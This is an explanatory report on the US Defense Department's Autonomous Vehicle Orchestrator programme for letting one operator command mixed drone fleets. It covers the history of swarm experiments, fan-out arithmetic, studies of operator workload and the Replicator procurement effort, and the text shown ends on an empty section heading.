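# The Pentagon's Software for Commanding Groups of Drones: The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

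## What the Pentagon announced in November 2026

The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator (AVO) is a US Department of Defense software programme meant to let one person command a group of unmanned aircraft, boats, submarines or ground vehicles, even when the vehicles differ in type and maker. The department, commonly known as the Pentagon, has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. It started AVO in January 2026 as the AVO Challenge, a competition among companies for up to $100 million in prizes. On 19 November 2026 it announced that the programme had advanced. The competition was still running then, and the results were not public.

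The programme is a response to a shortage of people. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) reported that each drone usually needs at least one trained operator for all but the most basic tasks. That is manageable for a force with a few large drones. But Ukraine sent more than a million drones to its front-line units in 2025, and those units operate them one at a time, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026). American commanders cannot spare the troops to do the same, yet the Pentagon is buying on a similar scale. It has asked industry for more than 300,000 cheap drones, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*. Flying even a tenth of them at once, with one operator each, would take 30,000 people.

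### The statement of 19 November

Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) closely summarizes the Pentagon's statement and was published the same day. The central claim is that AVO lets a single operator direct a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles across several domains, the military term for settings in which forces operate, such as air, land or sea. The aim is for one person to command, for example, a scout aircraft, two robot boats and a ground vehicle on the beach as one team.

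The Pentagon stressed that AVO is software, not another vehicle. Companies in the competition are building a layer that connects drones the military already has or will buy. The evaluators want that layer to work with any manufacturer's drones (the department calls this "vehicle-agnostic") and to handle larger groups. They also want operators to understand what the vehicles are doing, not just be able to give them tasks.

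Maj. Zack Laser and his team lead the work. Senior Chief Petty Officer Max Strasiser spoke for it. He is a Navy SEAL and the chief operating officer of Project Agincourt, the team preparing a new military command for drones. Strasiser said that AVO "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations", and that the work with industry would cut operators' workload, speed up responses and widen commanders' options. He gave no figures. Workload can be measured, for instance by adding vehicles until the operator starts to miss things, and a programme ten months old presumably has some such measurements. If the Pentagon releases them, it will probably do so with the results, which it promised to publish when the competition is complete.

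Sputnik's *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026) quotes the Pentagon as saying that AVO is "designed to enable" a single operator to direct the fleet. Newsroom America's paraphrase says that AVO "enables" this, which implies that the software can already do it. Sputnik is Russian state media and a poor authority on the American military, but here it was mostly copying a press release, and its account otherwise agrees with Newsroom America's. The Pentagon's own wording describes only an aim, and this more cautious reading is the right one because the Pentagon did not describe any test in which one operator commanded a mixed fleet.

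### What was new and what was not

Most of the substance of the November announcement was ten months old. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys from commercial technology companies, launched the competition on 13 January with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which had taken over an earlier drone-buying drive called Replicator. DIU's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) already described the whole idea, which was software that turns a commander's wishes into instructions for a fleet of vehicles from any maker. Sputnik's "Announces Development" headline could easily give readers the impression that the project began in November.

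The Air Force, Army, Marine Corps and Special Operations Command all have initiatives similar to AVO, for controllers that work across different unmanned systems, according to Shephard's *US military seeks common controllers for drones and robotic systems*.

The new parts of the announcement mostly concern who is in charge and what the software is for. In January, the heads of DIU and DAWG spoke for AVO. By November, Strasiser did, who also holds a post in the office that has directed nearly all Pentagon drone programmes since the summer. The Pentagon also tied AVO more closely to its plans to buy cheap drones in bulk. Unlike at the January launch, it now presents the software as the way to use "low-cost consumable drones in mass", where "consumable" means cheap enough to lose.

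The Pentagon named no winner and announced no contract. It also gave no price, number of drones or date for giving the software to soldiers. The missing contract is the most informative of these omissions. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief and then also acting head of DIU, promised in January that companies able to perform would "move immediately into follow‑on contracts". A contract would therefore be the first public sign that something had worked well enough to buy.

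Breaking Defense reported in January that the stages of the competition would follow one another over about six months. Entries closed on 25 January, so at that pace the last stage should have fallen in the summer, but the competition was still incomplete in November. That could mean a delay, extra stages or a slow final assessment. The word "advanced" in the statement fits all three, and nothing else in the statement shows which is correct.

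### Remote control, autonomy and the orchestrator

In remote control, a person steers a machine over a link, moment by moment. It is like directing a delivery van by phoning the driver and dictating every turn. This works, but one person can only manage one van properly, so a fleet of ten vans needs ten people.

If the drivers can read a map, she can give each of them an address and let them choose the route. Autonomy is a vehicle's ability to carry out a task without a person steering it, and it comes in degrees. A drone that holds its height in a gust of wind has a little, one that finds its own way around a hill has more, and one that can pick out a tank and fly into it has a lot.

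Ten capable drivers still need ten lists of addresses, and somebody has to redo the lists when a van breaks down. So she hires a dispatcher and gives him the day's goals: deliver the hospital's parcels by noon, keep everyone off the old bridge, and save fuel where possible. The dispatcher decides who goes where, tells each driver, and reports back to her. An orchestrator is software that does the dispatcher's job. It turns a person's order to a group of drones into tasks for each drone and reports progress to that person.

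Armed forces call the kind of order she gives the dispatcher "commander's intent". It states the desired result, with its limits, timing and priorities, and leaves the method to those who carry it out. Lt. Gen. Frank Donovan, then director of DAWG, said at the January launch that he wanted people to give such orders to drones in plain language instead of "clicking through menus". Breaking Defense quoted a sample order from the guidance to companies, under which the vehicles must hold position, save their batteries and wait for further orders unless a threat crosses a named line. To act on that short order, the software has to determine what counts as a threat, where the line runs and which vehicle should watch it.

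The van comparison overstates the software's common sense. A human dispatcher knows without being told that a driver should not run red lights to reach the hospital by noon, whereas an orchestrator has only the common sense its makers managed to build or train into it.

### Why "mixed fleet" and "swarm" are different claims

The word "swarm" comes from headlines by Sputnik, Bloomberg (*OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial*, 2026), and, in January, Breaking Defense and Defense One. It does not appear in Newsroom America's summary or in DIU's January announcement. The journalists had some reason to use it, since the Pentagon uses the word elsewhere. The founding memo of its new drone office, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, lists "Swarming Software" among the things the office controls.

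Still, "swarm" and "mixed fleet" mean different things. A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, so a person directs the group rather than each drone. In the van business, the equivalent would be drivers who radio each other and swap parcels without asking anyone. A mixed fleet is a group of vehicles of different types and makers, possibly spread across air, land and sea. Its members don't need to communicate with one another, because the dispatcher can do all the coordinating. A group can be either, both or neither.

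On 8 January 2026, five days before the AVO launch, the Pentagon ran the first experiment in a series called Swarm Forge. Breaking Defense described a video in which one drone led three expendable attack drones, which hit three simulated tanks within seconds of each other. The defence contractor Auterion said its software had coordinated the group. This was a real swarm, though a small one, but all four aircraft ran on one company's software. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that one person could command an aircraft from one firm together with a boat from another. Mixed fleets are hard to command because each maker's vehicle may take different commands and report its position, fuel and faults in a different form. A program could handle all of those differences without creating a swarm, by directing each vehicle separately while no two of them coordinated directly.

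The Pentagon did not say how many drones AVO would command, though "swarm" also suggests hundreds. Defense One reported that an earlier Navy event named SWARM used only about a dozen boats in very simple manoeuvres. "Mixed fleet" is a safer description to hold the programme to.

### Approving an action and supervising it

How much the human decides can vary under either term. In one arrangement, often called "human in the loop", the machine waits for a person to approve each important action before taking it. In the other, "human on the loop", the machine goes ahead by itself unless a person who is watching steps in. The van owner could likewise insist that every driver ring her before handing over a parcel, or she could follow the vans on a map and ring only when one seems to be going wrong.

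Approval becomes harder to keep up as the group grows. If each drone needs a decision every thirty seconds, an operator with ten drones must make one every three seconds on average. So software that lets one person command many vehicles creates pressure to move from approval to supervision, whatever anyone intends. In May, Breaking Defense (2026) quoted the drone-software company Shield AI describing its goal as teams of autonomous systems working together "under the supervision of a single operator".

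Supervision depends on a working radio link. If an enemy jams it, the supervisor can neither see what the drones are doing nor stop them. In its guidance to the companies, DIU warned that connections would be intermittent and asked for displays that prevent "false assumptions of control".

A human and software can also divide the decisions. In the Swarm Forge test, a human operator designated the targets and left the details of the attack to the software, Auterion told Breaking Defense.

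It is unclear where AVO falls on this scale. Donovan said in January that the human, whom he called "the ethical decision maker", must always understand what the system is doing and why. That standard is demanding, but it does not require the human to approve the system's actions. Strasiser's phrase about the operator "at the center" would fit a system with or without such approval. Similarly, Defense One wrote that Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, read closely, subordinates them to human judgment but does not necessarily require a human's direct control.

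### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

- August 2023: The Pentagon announces Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years.
- November 2024: It adds a second batch of systems, some of them classified, as U.S. Indo-Pacific Command described.
- 10 July 2025: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth loosens the rules on small drones and gives unit commanders more authority over them.
- August 2025: Replicator misses its delivery goal, by Defense One's account.
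- 2 December 2025: The Pentagon announces its plan for hundreds of thousands of cheap attack drones, a date that comes from Army Recognition's *U.S. Aims a Massive Fleet of Low-Cost Attack Drones*.
- 8 January 2026: In the first Swarm Forge experiment, four drones attack three simulated tanks.
- 13 January 2026: DIU, DAWG and the Navy launch the AVO Challenge.
- 13 February 2026: Bloomberg reports, from unnamed sources, that two of the selected companies have partnered with OpenAI.
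- 16 February 2026: SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI are competing too, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026).
- 1 July 2026: The Pentagon announces a single office for drone programmes in a release reprinted in Seapower's *Department of War Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026).
- 30 September 2026: Hegseth announces an Autonomous Warfare Command and sets up Project Agincourt to prepare it, as reported by Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*.
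- 19 November 2026: The Pentagon announces that AVO has advanced.
- 30 November 2026: The heads of Project Agincourt issue an internal memo that sets 1 October 2027 as the new command's target for initial operations, as reported two days later by Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

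## How many drones can one person command? Experiments up to 2024

One person can command only as many drones as she has time to attend to. Even a drone that flies itself occasionally needs a person to give it a new task, fix a fault or make a decision its software cannot. *GURU* (2026), a paper on software for supervising teams of aircraft, lists the tasks she might have to do for each aircraft in turn: choose a route, resolve a collision, assign an objective, recover a broken radio link. By the time she reaches the last aircraft, the first one's situation has changed.

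The Pentagon was working on ways for one person to command many drones long before AVO. Between 2014 and 2021, its experiments grew from 13 boats under one person to well over a hundred small robots, though the larger numbers are sometimes misleading.

### Fan-out

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can manage at once "fan-out". It depends on two lengths of time. The first is neglect tolerance (NT), which is how long a robot keeps working properly after the operator turns away from it. The other is interaction time (IT), which is how long she needs for each intervention. The formula is:

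FO = NT/IT + 1

Suppose the operator spends 30 seconds on a robot, which then runs well by itself for 120 seconds. In that time she can serve four other robots, so she can handle five in total (120/30 + 1 = 5).

By this arithmetic, commanding 100 robots is hard. If each intervention still takes 30 seconds, every robot has to run alone for 99 × 30 = 2,970 seconds, or almost 50 minutes. Commanding the robots in groups greatly shortens that time. If the operator divides them into 10 groups of 10, and an order to a group takes no longer than an order to one robot, each group has to run alone for only 9 × 30 = 270 seconds, or four and a half minutes.

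Grouping saves time on orders that robots can share, such as "search these buildings", but almost none on problems that affect one robot at a time. If each robot occasionally gets stuck in a way that only a person can fix, a group of ten will need help ten times as often as a single robot. For the group to go 270 seconds on average without needing help, each robot has to go about 2,700 seconds, which is hardly less than before. So grouping helps only if software can handle most of the individual problems.

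Measured values of fan-out tend to be small. *Plan or not* (2014) had people work with a remote robot on a search-and-rescue task, and calculated a fan-out of 2.30 when the robot could plan for itself and 1.66 when it could not. By the formula, the robot took up about 43% of the operator's time in the first case and 60% in the second. In earlier experiments by Olsen and Wood, people assigned goals to simulated search robots. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that the benefit of extra robots in those experiments leveled off at about eight, but its own tests found no such plateau for some tasks.

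The number of drones one person can command depends on the task and the controls as much as on the person. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) concludes from earlier research that it is impractical to define one manageable swarm size for all purposes. A claim that one person can command 100 drones therefore means little without a description of what the drones were doing.

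### What the formula leaves out

In the formula, the robots need help one after another, but real breakdowns come at random. In the five-robot example, each robot needs the operator a fifth of the time. If those times are random and independent, two or more robots need her at once about 26% of the time, and all but one have to wait. In practice, overlaps would be more frequent, because a waiting robot still needs help when the next one breaks down.

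Problems also tend to affect many drones at once. Jamming or a strong wind disrupts every drone in the area, and a fleet that usually needs one intervention a minute may then need thirty.

The formula also has the operator intervening every second, which leaves her no time to look at the whole picture. She gradually loses situational awareness, the military's term for knowing where everything is and what is going on. Each time she returns to a robot, she then has to work out what it has been doing, so IT grows with the fleet instead of staying fixed as the formula assumes.

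Fan-out usually describes identical robots, as *Human-Robot Interaction using VAHR* (2023) points out, but the operator of a mixed fleet, such as boats and aircraft, has to switch between machines that behave differently. The paper also describes how people who distrust a robot keep watching it after giving it an order, so a robot that could safely run alone for ten minutes doesn't free up an operator who checks it every minute.

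Some problems don't trigger a request for help. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for long-range research, ran a contest in which teams of robots explored underground spaces, with one human supervisor per team. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021), one team's account, says that the designers at first planned for very little human involvement. At their first event in a tunnel, however, the supervisor noticed that robots were sometimes reporting the wrong objects in the wrong places. A robot sending a false report looks the same on a screen as one sending a true report, so somebody has to check. The supervisor's workload rose substantially as the fleet grew, and the team had to improve the controls to reduce it.

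### The Navy's boats, 2014 and 2016

In August 2014 the Navy spent two weeks testing unmanned boats on the James River in Virginia. As many as 13 of them escorted a ship, and when a simulated enemy vessel appeared they moved to surround it, according to the Office of Naval Research's *The Future Is Now* (2014). Each boat carried a kit called CARACaS that let it choose its own route and coordinate its movements with the others. Tucker (2014) reported in *Inside the Navy’s Secret Swarm Robot Experiment* that NASA had originally designed the system for a Mars rover.

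Rear Adm. Matthew Klunder, the Navy's research chief, told reporters that a manoeuvre that used to take 40 people now took one. Forty people is about three for each of the 13 boats, so he was presumably counting the crews of ordinary boats. That is a real saving, but it doesn't show how busy the one remaining person was. The Navy also said in its release that the boats ran under "either autonomous or remote control", but didn't give the number that ran autonomously at any one time. If sailors were steering some of them remotely, the ratio of boats to people was lower than 13 to one.

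Only the supervising sailor could decide to fire weapons. If a boat lost contact, Tucker wrote, it went "dead in the water". This rule is sensible on a river in Virginia, but it would stop the whole fleet if an enemy jammed the radios.

The next trial, in the lower Chesapeake Bay in October 2016, used fewer boats but gave the software more to do. The Office of Naval Research's *Autonomous Swarmboats* (2016) describes the trial, and a photo caption published with it gives the number of boats as four. The boats patrolled a large area of open water. When an unknown vessel entered, the boats' software jointly selected one boat to approach it and classify it as harmless or suspicious. Other boats helped track the vessel or continued the patrol, while a human supervisor received status updates.

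The second trial is more relevant to AVO than the 2014 trial, even though it used four boats instead of 13. Its boats could divide up the work among themselves, a job that would otherwise take the operator's time and that the boats in 2014 could not yet do. However, one person could probably manage four boats with much simpler software.

### LOCUST, 2015 and 2016

The Navy's Low-Cost UAV Swarming Technology (LOCUST) programme fired small drones out of tubes in quick succession. The Office of Naval Research's *LOCUST* (2015) reported that nine drones flew in formation in early 2015 without a person steering them, while a human monitored them and could take control. In June 2016 the Navy launched 31 Coyote drones in about 40 seconds at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. *Navy to Demo Swarming Drones at Sea in July* (Seck, 2016) gave their price as $15,000 each. The trade publication FlightGlobal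 counted 30 drones instead of 31 and said 25 of them had flown before.

Lee Mastroianni, who managed the programme, told Seck that the operator's role was "supervisory", meaning that the operator watches and can "reach in and change things". FlightGlobal reported that a central program gave each Coyote a role and reassigned the roles if priorities changed. This is close to an orchestrator's job, and it differs from the approach used with the boats, which negotiated with one another. Raytheon, which makes the Coyote, told the magazine that both 2016 demonstrations met every objective, but it had a commercial interest in saying so.

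In 2026, Defense One called the LOCUST manoeuvres choreographed. If that is right, the number of drones flown is weak evidence of how many one person can command. The operator of a choreographed flight has almost nothing to decide, so NT is about as long as the flight, and she could watch 300 drones as easily as 30. LOCUST showed that the Navy could get a lot of cheap drones into the air quickly and keep them from hitting each other.

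### Perdix, 2016

In October 2016, three F/A-18 fighters released 103 small Perdix drones over China Lake, California. The drones came out of dispensers that normally eject flares and had to survive ejection at 0.6 times the speed of sound. They made decisions collectively, flew in changing formations and closed the gaps when a drone dropped out, according to the Pentagon's release, *Department of Defense Announces Successful Micro-Drone Demonstration*. An F-16 had released 20 Perdix drones over Alaska the year before.

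Perdix was a swarm in the strict sense. William Roper, who ran the office behind it, said that every drone communicated with every other and that the swarm "has no leader". LOCUST, by contrast, depended on its central program. A leaderless swarm can lose any member and carry on, but communication among all its drones takes up radio bandwidth. In Air & Space Magazine's *Drones Swarm Like Gnats in Navy Video*, Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who directed Duke University's robotics programme at the time, said that swarm size had no limit in theory but that bandwidth limited it in practice.

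It may seem odd that the human doesn't appear in her answer. The reason is that nobody was controlling 103 drones. The people in charge gave the swarm "plays", as a coach does, and the drones worked out how to carry them out. With a single group, the formula gives no upper limit on the number of drones in it. The difficulty moves to the playbook, because an operator who needs something that isn't in it has no quick way of asking for it. (Giving orders in ordinary language is one attempt to get around this.)

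The Pentagon did not say in its release how many people directed the swarm or how hard they worked. The drones also faced no enemy. The test therefore showed impressive flying and engineering, but it is weak evidence of how many drones one person can command.

### OFFSET, 2017 to 2021

DARPA worked more directly on the human side of the problem. According to *GURU*, which cites a 2019 DARPA report, one mission commander in a programme called CODE supervised several cooperating aircraft, in some trials without radio contact or GPS. Another DARPA programme, OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), began in 2017 and aimed to give a small infantry unit up to 250 air and ground robots to use in a city.

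Timothy Chung, the programme's manager, did not want "100-250 Soldiers or Marines running around with joysticks". He told Steinquest (2021), in *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program*, that lessons from controlling one robot, or five, do not carry over to a hundred, so his team had to invent new ways of interacting with robots. Chung described the goal as two people, "a single operator working alongside a swarm commander".

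Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman each built a complete swarm from small commercial drones and wheeled robots. The companies tested the swarms in six field experiments. In the last, held in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, on the Kentucky-Tennessee border, the swarms had to map a mock town and find a "high-value target" while avoiding simulated enemies.

According to the defence publisher Janes, both companies aimed before that experiment to have one operator control 200 or more drones. Both fell short. C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* reports that one Raytheon operator controlled 130 real drones and 30 simulated ones, and one Northrop operator controlled 174 vehicles. Northrop said that in roughly 20 minutes its swarm detected about 600 of the objects DARPA had placed in the town, and that it could keep the swarm going for up to three and a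 half hours. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) reports more than 300 vehicles, but that figure is for both swarms operating together.

The companies' figures give the number of vehicles under control but don't show how the operator was coping. There is detailed information about that for Raytheon's swarm.

### Can one person supervise 100 robots?

In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" in the first line. They belonged to the Raytheon-led team and were assessing their own team's system, but their account is unusually frank and gives enough detail for a reader to disagree with their answer.

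The operator, called the swarm commander, stood in a room with none of the robots in sight, wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a model on a table. The commander gave orders called tactics, such as to inspect the outside of a certain building. A program called the dispatcher then picked suitable robots nearby and sent them the instructions, and the robots planned their own routes. Their batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, far less than the 50 minutes of independent operation that the formula requires for 100 separate robots. The drones therefore also had to fly home by themselves so that people could change the batteries.

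Both commanders had helped develop the system. They had worked on the project since it began in 2017 and used the headset for three to eight hours a week. No soldier commanded the swarm. A DARPA contractor told Steinquest that a soldier was meant to do so for the first time at an Army exercise the following year.

To measure workload, the researchers fitted the commander with a chest strap for heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone for speech. A meter on the table recorded noise. Every five seconds, neural networks turned these readings into estimates of mental, physical, hearing and speaking effort, and the researchers combined the estimates into one score from 0 to 100. A commander who scored 60 or more counted as overloaded, and one who scored 25 or less counted as having too little to do. About every ten minutes, the researchers also asked the commander to rate his or her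 own workload.

They had 12,181 usable scores from 12 shifts. Of these, 377 (3.1%) were in the overload range. (The paper gives 3.2%, apparently from dividing by the number of normal scores instead of the total.) At one score every five seconds, that is about 31 minutes of overload in 17 hours. Overload occurred in eight of the 12 shifts. No score was low enough to indicate too little work.

The shift records of Adams and colleagues show how the overload was distributed. The vehicle columns give the number of vehicles available, not the number moving at once.

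| November 2021 | Commander | Real vehicles | Simulated vehicles | Share of scores in overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11th (four shifts, indoors) | Both, in turn | 0 | 17 to 93 | 3.9% |
| 12th | Second | 55 | 25 | 3.3% |
| 13th | First | 74 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 14th | First | Up to 93 | 80 to 118 | 0.5% |
| 16th | Second | 91 | 30 | 7.7% |
| 17th, noon | Second | 81 (118 planned) | 30 to 125 | 6.1% |
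| 17th, afternoon | First | 31 | 0 | 0% |
| 18th, morning | Second | 27 | 0 | 2.3% |
| 18th, afternoon | Both together (first measured) | 140 | 50 | 0% |

Overload did not simply rise with the number of vehicles. The first commander had up to 93 real vehicles on the 14th and was hardly ever overloaded, while the second was overloaded more often with 27. This may partly be due to differences between the two people. In the shifts at the mock town, the second commander's scores indicated overload about 5% of the time and the first's less than 1%. But they worked on different days with different problems, and two people are too few to separate the effect of the person from that of the conditions.

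One of the worst days was the 16th, when important visitors came to watch and the team wanted as many robots moving as possible. The commander launched the whole fleet at once, and many robots got in each other's way. Normally a commander would wait for the robots to resolve this on their own, but because visitors were watching, the commander stepped in early. During the visit, 16% of the scores were in the overload range.

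On the 17th the radio network kept failing. The study's longest continuous overload lasted four and a quarter minutes, while the commander was struggling to send orders to just 30 simulated vehicles. Later in the same shift, with gusts of up to 28 miles per hour, drones of one model began to fall out of the sky. The commander could not call the rest back until position data returned to the headset some minutes later. The fan-out formula does not account for this case, in which many robots need help at the same moment and the operator can't reach any of them.

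Both commanders said that choosing individual robots by hand was a major burden. One felt "red lined" when the automatic selection was unreliable and every order needed a hand-picked list. Once, that commander had to pick out only simulated drones from a crowded launch area, knowing that a mistake could send a real one up next to the safety crew. Another time, the position data was at least half a minute old. "We were flying blind", the commander said. The same commander described the workload of running a prepared mission plan as fairly low. Both commanders also found interruptions from colleagues tiring.

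#### How much was real

Oregon State University's headline, *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, is a generous summary of the results. On the 16th, the commander sent out 74 different real vehicles during the visit, and reached 103 only after the team added 30 simulated ones. Both figures count the different vehicles sent out, not how many were moving at once. On the 17th, the commander had more than 100 vehicles under orders at once, but all of them were simulated. On the last afternoon, 140 real vehicles were ready, and two commanders sent out 110 different vehicles between them.

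Simulated robots are also easier to command than real ones, because in this system they always carried out their orders and never blocked each other's way. Four of the 12 shifts used only simulated robots, because it was raining and the team had moved to a hotel conference room.

The team also scripted much of each mission beforehand and refined the plans in simulation. The commander then loaded a plan, triggered its phases one by one, and wrote new orders when something unexpected happened. The plan for the 16th contained eight tactics, which were enough to launch the entire fleet. The robots did not have to recognise enemies or civilians, because DARPA used printed tags, similar to large barcodes, to represent them. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system that had to recognise real objects might make more mistakes and so give the commander more work.

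One person commanding 100 robots still needed other people to help run them. They swapped batteries, watched for safety, ran the dispatcher and walked around the launch area with a device that "revived" drones the simulated enemy had disabled. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET swarm whose team settled into five roles: a commander, an operator, an engineer who maintained the robots, a field operations officer and support staff.

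#### How good the measurement was

The 3.1% figure is uncertain. The researchers trained their neural networks on a laboratory task that imitated supervising a single aircraft, and they took the overload threshold from the same task. An eye tracker would not fit under the headset, so they used an average from an older model for visual effort. The score therefore would not show a jump in visual effort at a busy moment, though one of the commanders rated it as the largest part of the job. The noise meter worked only some of the time, and speech data was missing for several shifts.

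The software also made errors in the other direction, partly misreading the rise in heart rate caused by stress as physical effort. The commanders' own ratings averaged 33 out of 100, well below the software's average score of about 47. It is hard to say which is more accurate, because people do not always notice when they are overloaded. On the 17th, a distraction also caused the researchers to miss the only planned rating that would have coincided with a high score.

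The pattern in the workload results is more trustworthy than the percentage. Workload rose when commanders had to choose robots by hand or deal with failures, and it stayed moderate when the software worked as intended. This fits the arithmetic of fan-out and supports the idea of an orchestrator. The "Yes!" holds for an expert with a prepared plan, a supporting crew and about 90 real robots, but the study has not shown that it holds for an ordinary soldier facing a real enemy. Julie Adams, the lead author, made a similar point in The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*, calling the work a "first step" and not a final solution.

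### What newer studies add

Five years later, OFFSET is still a standard reference. *GURU*, from November 2026, cites it as the field evidence on large teams, but with a different emphasis from the original paper. It reports that one person could supervise 100 mixed robots, yet workload "repeatedly crossed an overload threshold". *GURU* proposes a screen that shows the operator what any aircraft has observed, what its goal is and where it will probably go next. That would help with the false reports from the underground contest, but checking the screen takes time, so the operator of a large fleet could do it for only a few aircraft.

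Hunt and colleagues studied the size of the swarm, which earlier experiments had mostly held constant. In practice it changes as drones crash, run out of power or join late. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones in four colours. In each clip one drone vanished, and the viewer had to say which colour it was and rate the effort from 1 to 7.

When the swarm had just grown by a few drones, people found the task no harder, and sometimes easier, than if the swarm had been that size all along. When it had just shrunk by a few, they found the task as hard or harder, as if some of the earlier strain remained. This difference faded when the swarm changed by eight drones or more, but accuracy fell after a large increase. If the same holds for real operators, losing a few drones relieves them less than one would expect, and software should add drones a few at a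 time.

That is very uncertain, because the effects were modest and the participants were members of the public, recruited online, who only had to watch. Hunt and colleagues note that software can do most of this monitoring, and that real operators would spend more of their time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems. Those are the two things the OFFSET commanders complained about most.

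## From buying drones to coordinating them, 2023 to 2026

The swarms in those experiments were research projects. In 2023 the Pentagon began trying to buy drones in bulk for ordinary units, and controlling them all became a practical problem. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary, announced the first bulk-buying effort, Replicator, on 28 August 2023. She promised to field thousands of affordable drones within two years and to learn how to buy such weapons faster (Robertson, 2025, *The Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ drone bonanza faces an uncertain future*).

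Hicks wanted large numbers of cheap drones to help the United States catch up with China. She said China's biggest advantage was mass, meaning more ships, missiles and people. The Pentagon calls such drones "attritable", meaning that commanders can accept losing them. In *Move Fast and Scale*, an insiders' history, Hicks and Sherman (2026) write that the worst obstacle was the gap between a working prototype and mass production. People in the business call this gap a "valley of death" because so many good products never make it that far.

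### What Replicator delivered

Replicator began without new money. The Pentagon asked Congress to let it move $300 million from existing programmes, many of which belonged to the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines. *Is Replicator Replicable?* (Haley, Harteveldt and Kessler, 2025), a study based on 29 interviews, found that the services resisted most once they learned they would be paying for much of it.

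The deadline was August 2025. That month T.S. Allen, who had run the drone-buying part of Replicator until early summer, said at an event recorded in the Brookings Institution's *Replicator and Beyond* (2025) that his team had delivered hundreds of drones and put thousands more on contract. He called that "sort of mission accomplished", but it fell short of Hicks's original promise that the Pentagon would field thousands. The exact number is classified. More drones may have been delivered between Allen's departure and the deadline, but The Washington Times (2025) still put the total at only hundreds in November.

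Responsible Statecraft, summarizing reporting by The Wall Street Journal, gives several reasons for the shortfall. Some drones were unreliable, and others cost too much or took too long to make. Some were unfinished, or only a concept, when the Pentagon chose them. The drones were also hard to connect to existing command systems, and the Pentagon struggled to buy software that could command large numbers of different drones. Defense One (2026) lists the same problems in very similar words, so it probably draws on the same reporting.

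Aditi Kumar, DIU's principal deputy director until early 2025, told the Brookings audience that some of the failures came from risks DIU took deliberately. DIU bought some drones that were ready for mass production, such as the Switchblade, a small flying bomb that circles until it finds a target. It also backed new companies that might not deliver within two years, because the country needed more manufacturers.

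The drones helped the units that received them. Allen described an Army brigade that had no modern drones when its commander took over. A year later it had Switchblades and two kinds of scout drone. The commander counted them among his most lethal weapons, but his staff then spent about an hour listing what still needed fixing.

### The software contracts of 2024

Kumar said that when Hicks promised thousands of drones, "we all went to hardware". She wished she had thought earlier about software, which in her view turned out to be the "real challenge". Thousands of drones are of little use to a commander who has no way to coordinate them.

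DIU shifted its focus fairly early. In February 2024, Capt. Alex Campbell, who ran its naval projects, said the second batch of Replicator purchases would also focus on software to make the drones work together (Albon, 2024, *Pentagon's Replicator effort will focus on software next*). But developers first needed data on how the drones performed, which was spread across many Pentagon offices. Allen said collecting it took about six months.

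DIU asked companies for proposals in July 2024 and announced seven winners on 20 November. Its release, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon unveils winners of Replicator software contracts*, divides the work into two projects.

| | ORIENT | ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Full name | Opportunistic, Resilient & Innovative Expeditionary Network Topology | Autonomous Collaborative Teaming |
| Job | Keep commanders and drones connected despite jamming and broken links | Automatically coordinate hundreds or thousands of drones across air, land and sea |
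| Companies that applied | 119 | 132 |
| Proposals | 130 | 165 |
| Winners | Aalyria, Higher Ground, IoT/AI, Viasat | Anduril Industries, L3Harris Technologies, Swarm Aero |

ORIENT was meant to improve the drones' communications, and ACT was meant to coordinate the drones. The ORIENT companies had to join long-distance links, such as satellites, to local "mesh" networks, in which each drone passes on messages for its neighbours. If an enemy cuts the long-distance link, the drones can still reach one another. Viasat's part was a system that manages traffic across several networks, according to *Viasat to provide advanced network orchestration for Defense Innovation Unit's Autonomous Systems* (Oxford, 2024).

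The ACT companies were supposed to build something very close to an orchestrator. L3Harris (2024) described its task as a single control system for "hundreds – or even thousands" of aircraft, ground vehicles and boats. Anduril's Lattice software was to coordinate thousands of drones without reliable communications or satellite navigation, according to ASDNews' *DIU Selects Anduril to Enable Collaborative Autonomy for Replicator Systems* (2024). DIU called the goal "heterogeneous collaboration", which means drones of different types working together. C4ISRNet (2024) reported that DIU expected this of Replicator drones due to be fielded within a year.

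That was far too optimistic. Nine months later Kumar said of such mixed groups, "We're not there yet." She also said the difficulty jumped at around 30 drones, far fewer than the hundreds or thousands in the contracts. One operator in DARPA's OFFSET programme had controlled 174 vehicles in 2021, but each OFFSET team had built its swarm as a single system. The ACT companies had to coordinate drones that other firms had designed for other purposes.

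#### What became of them

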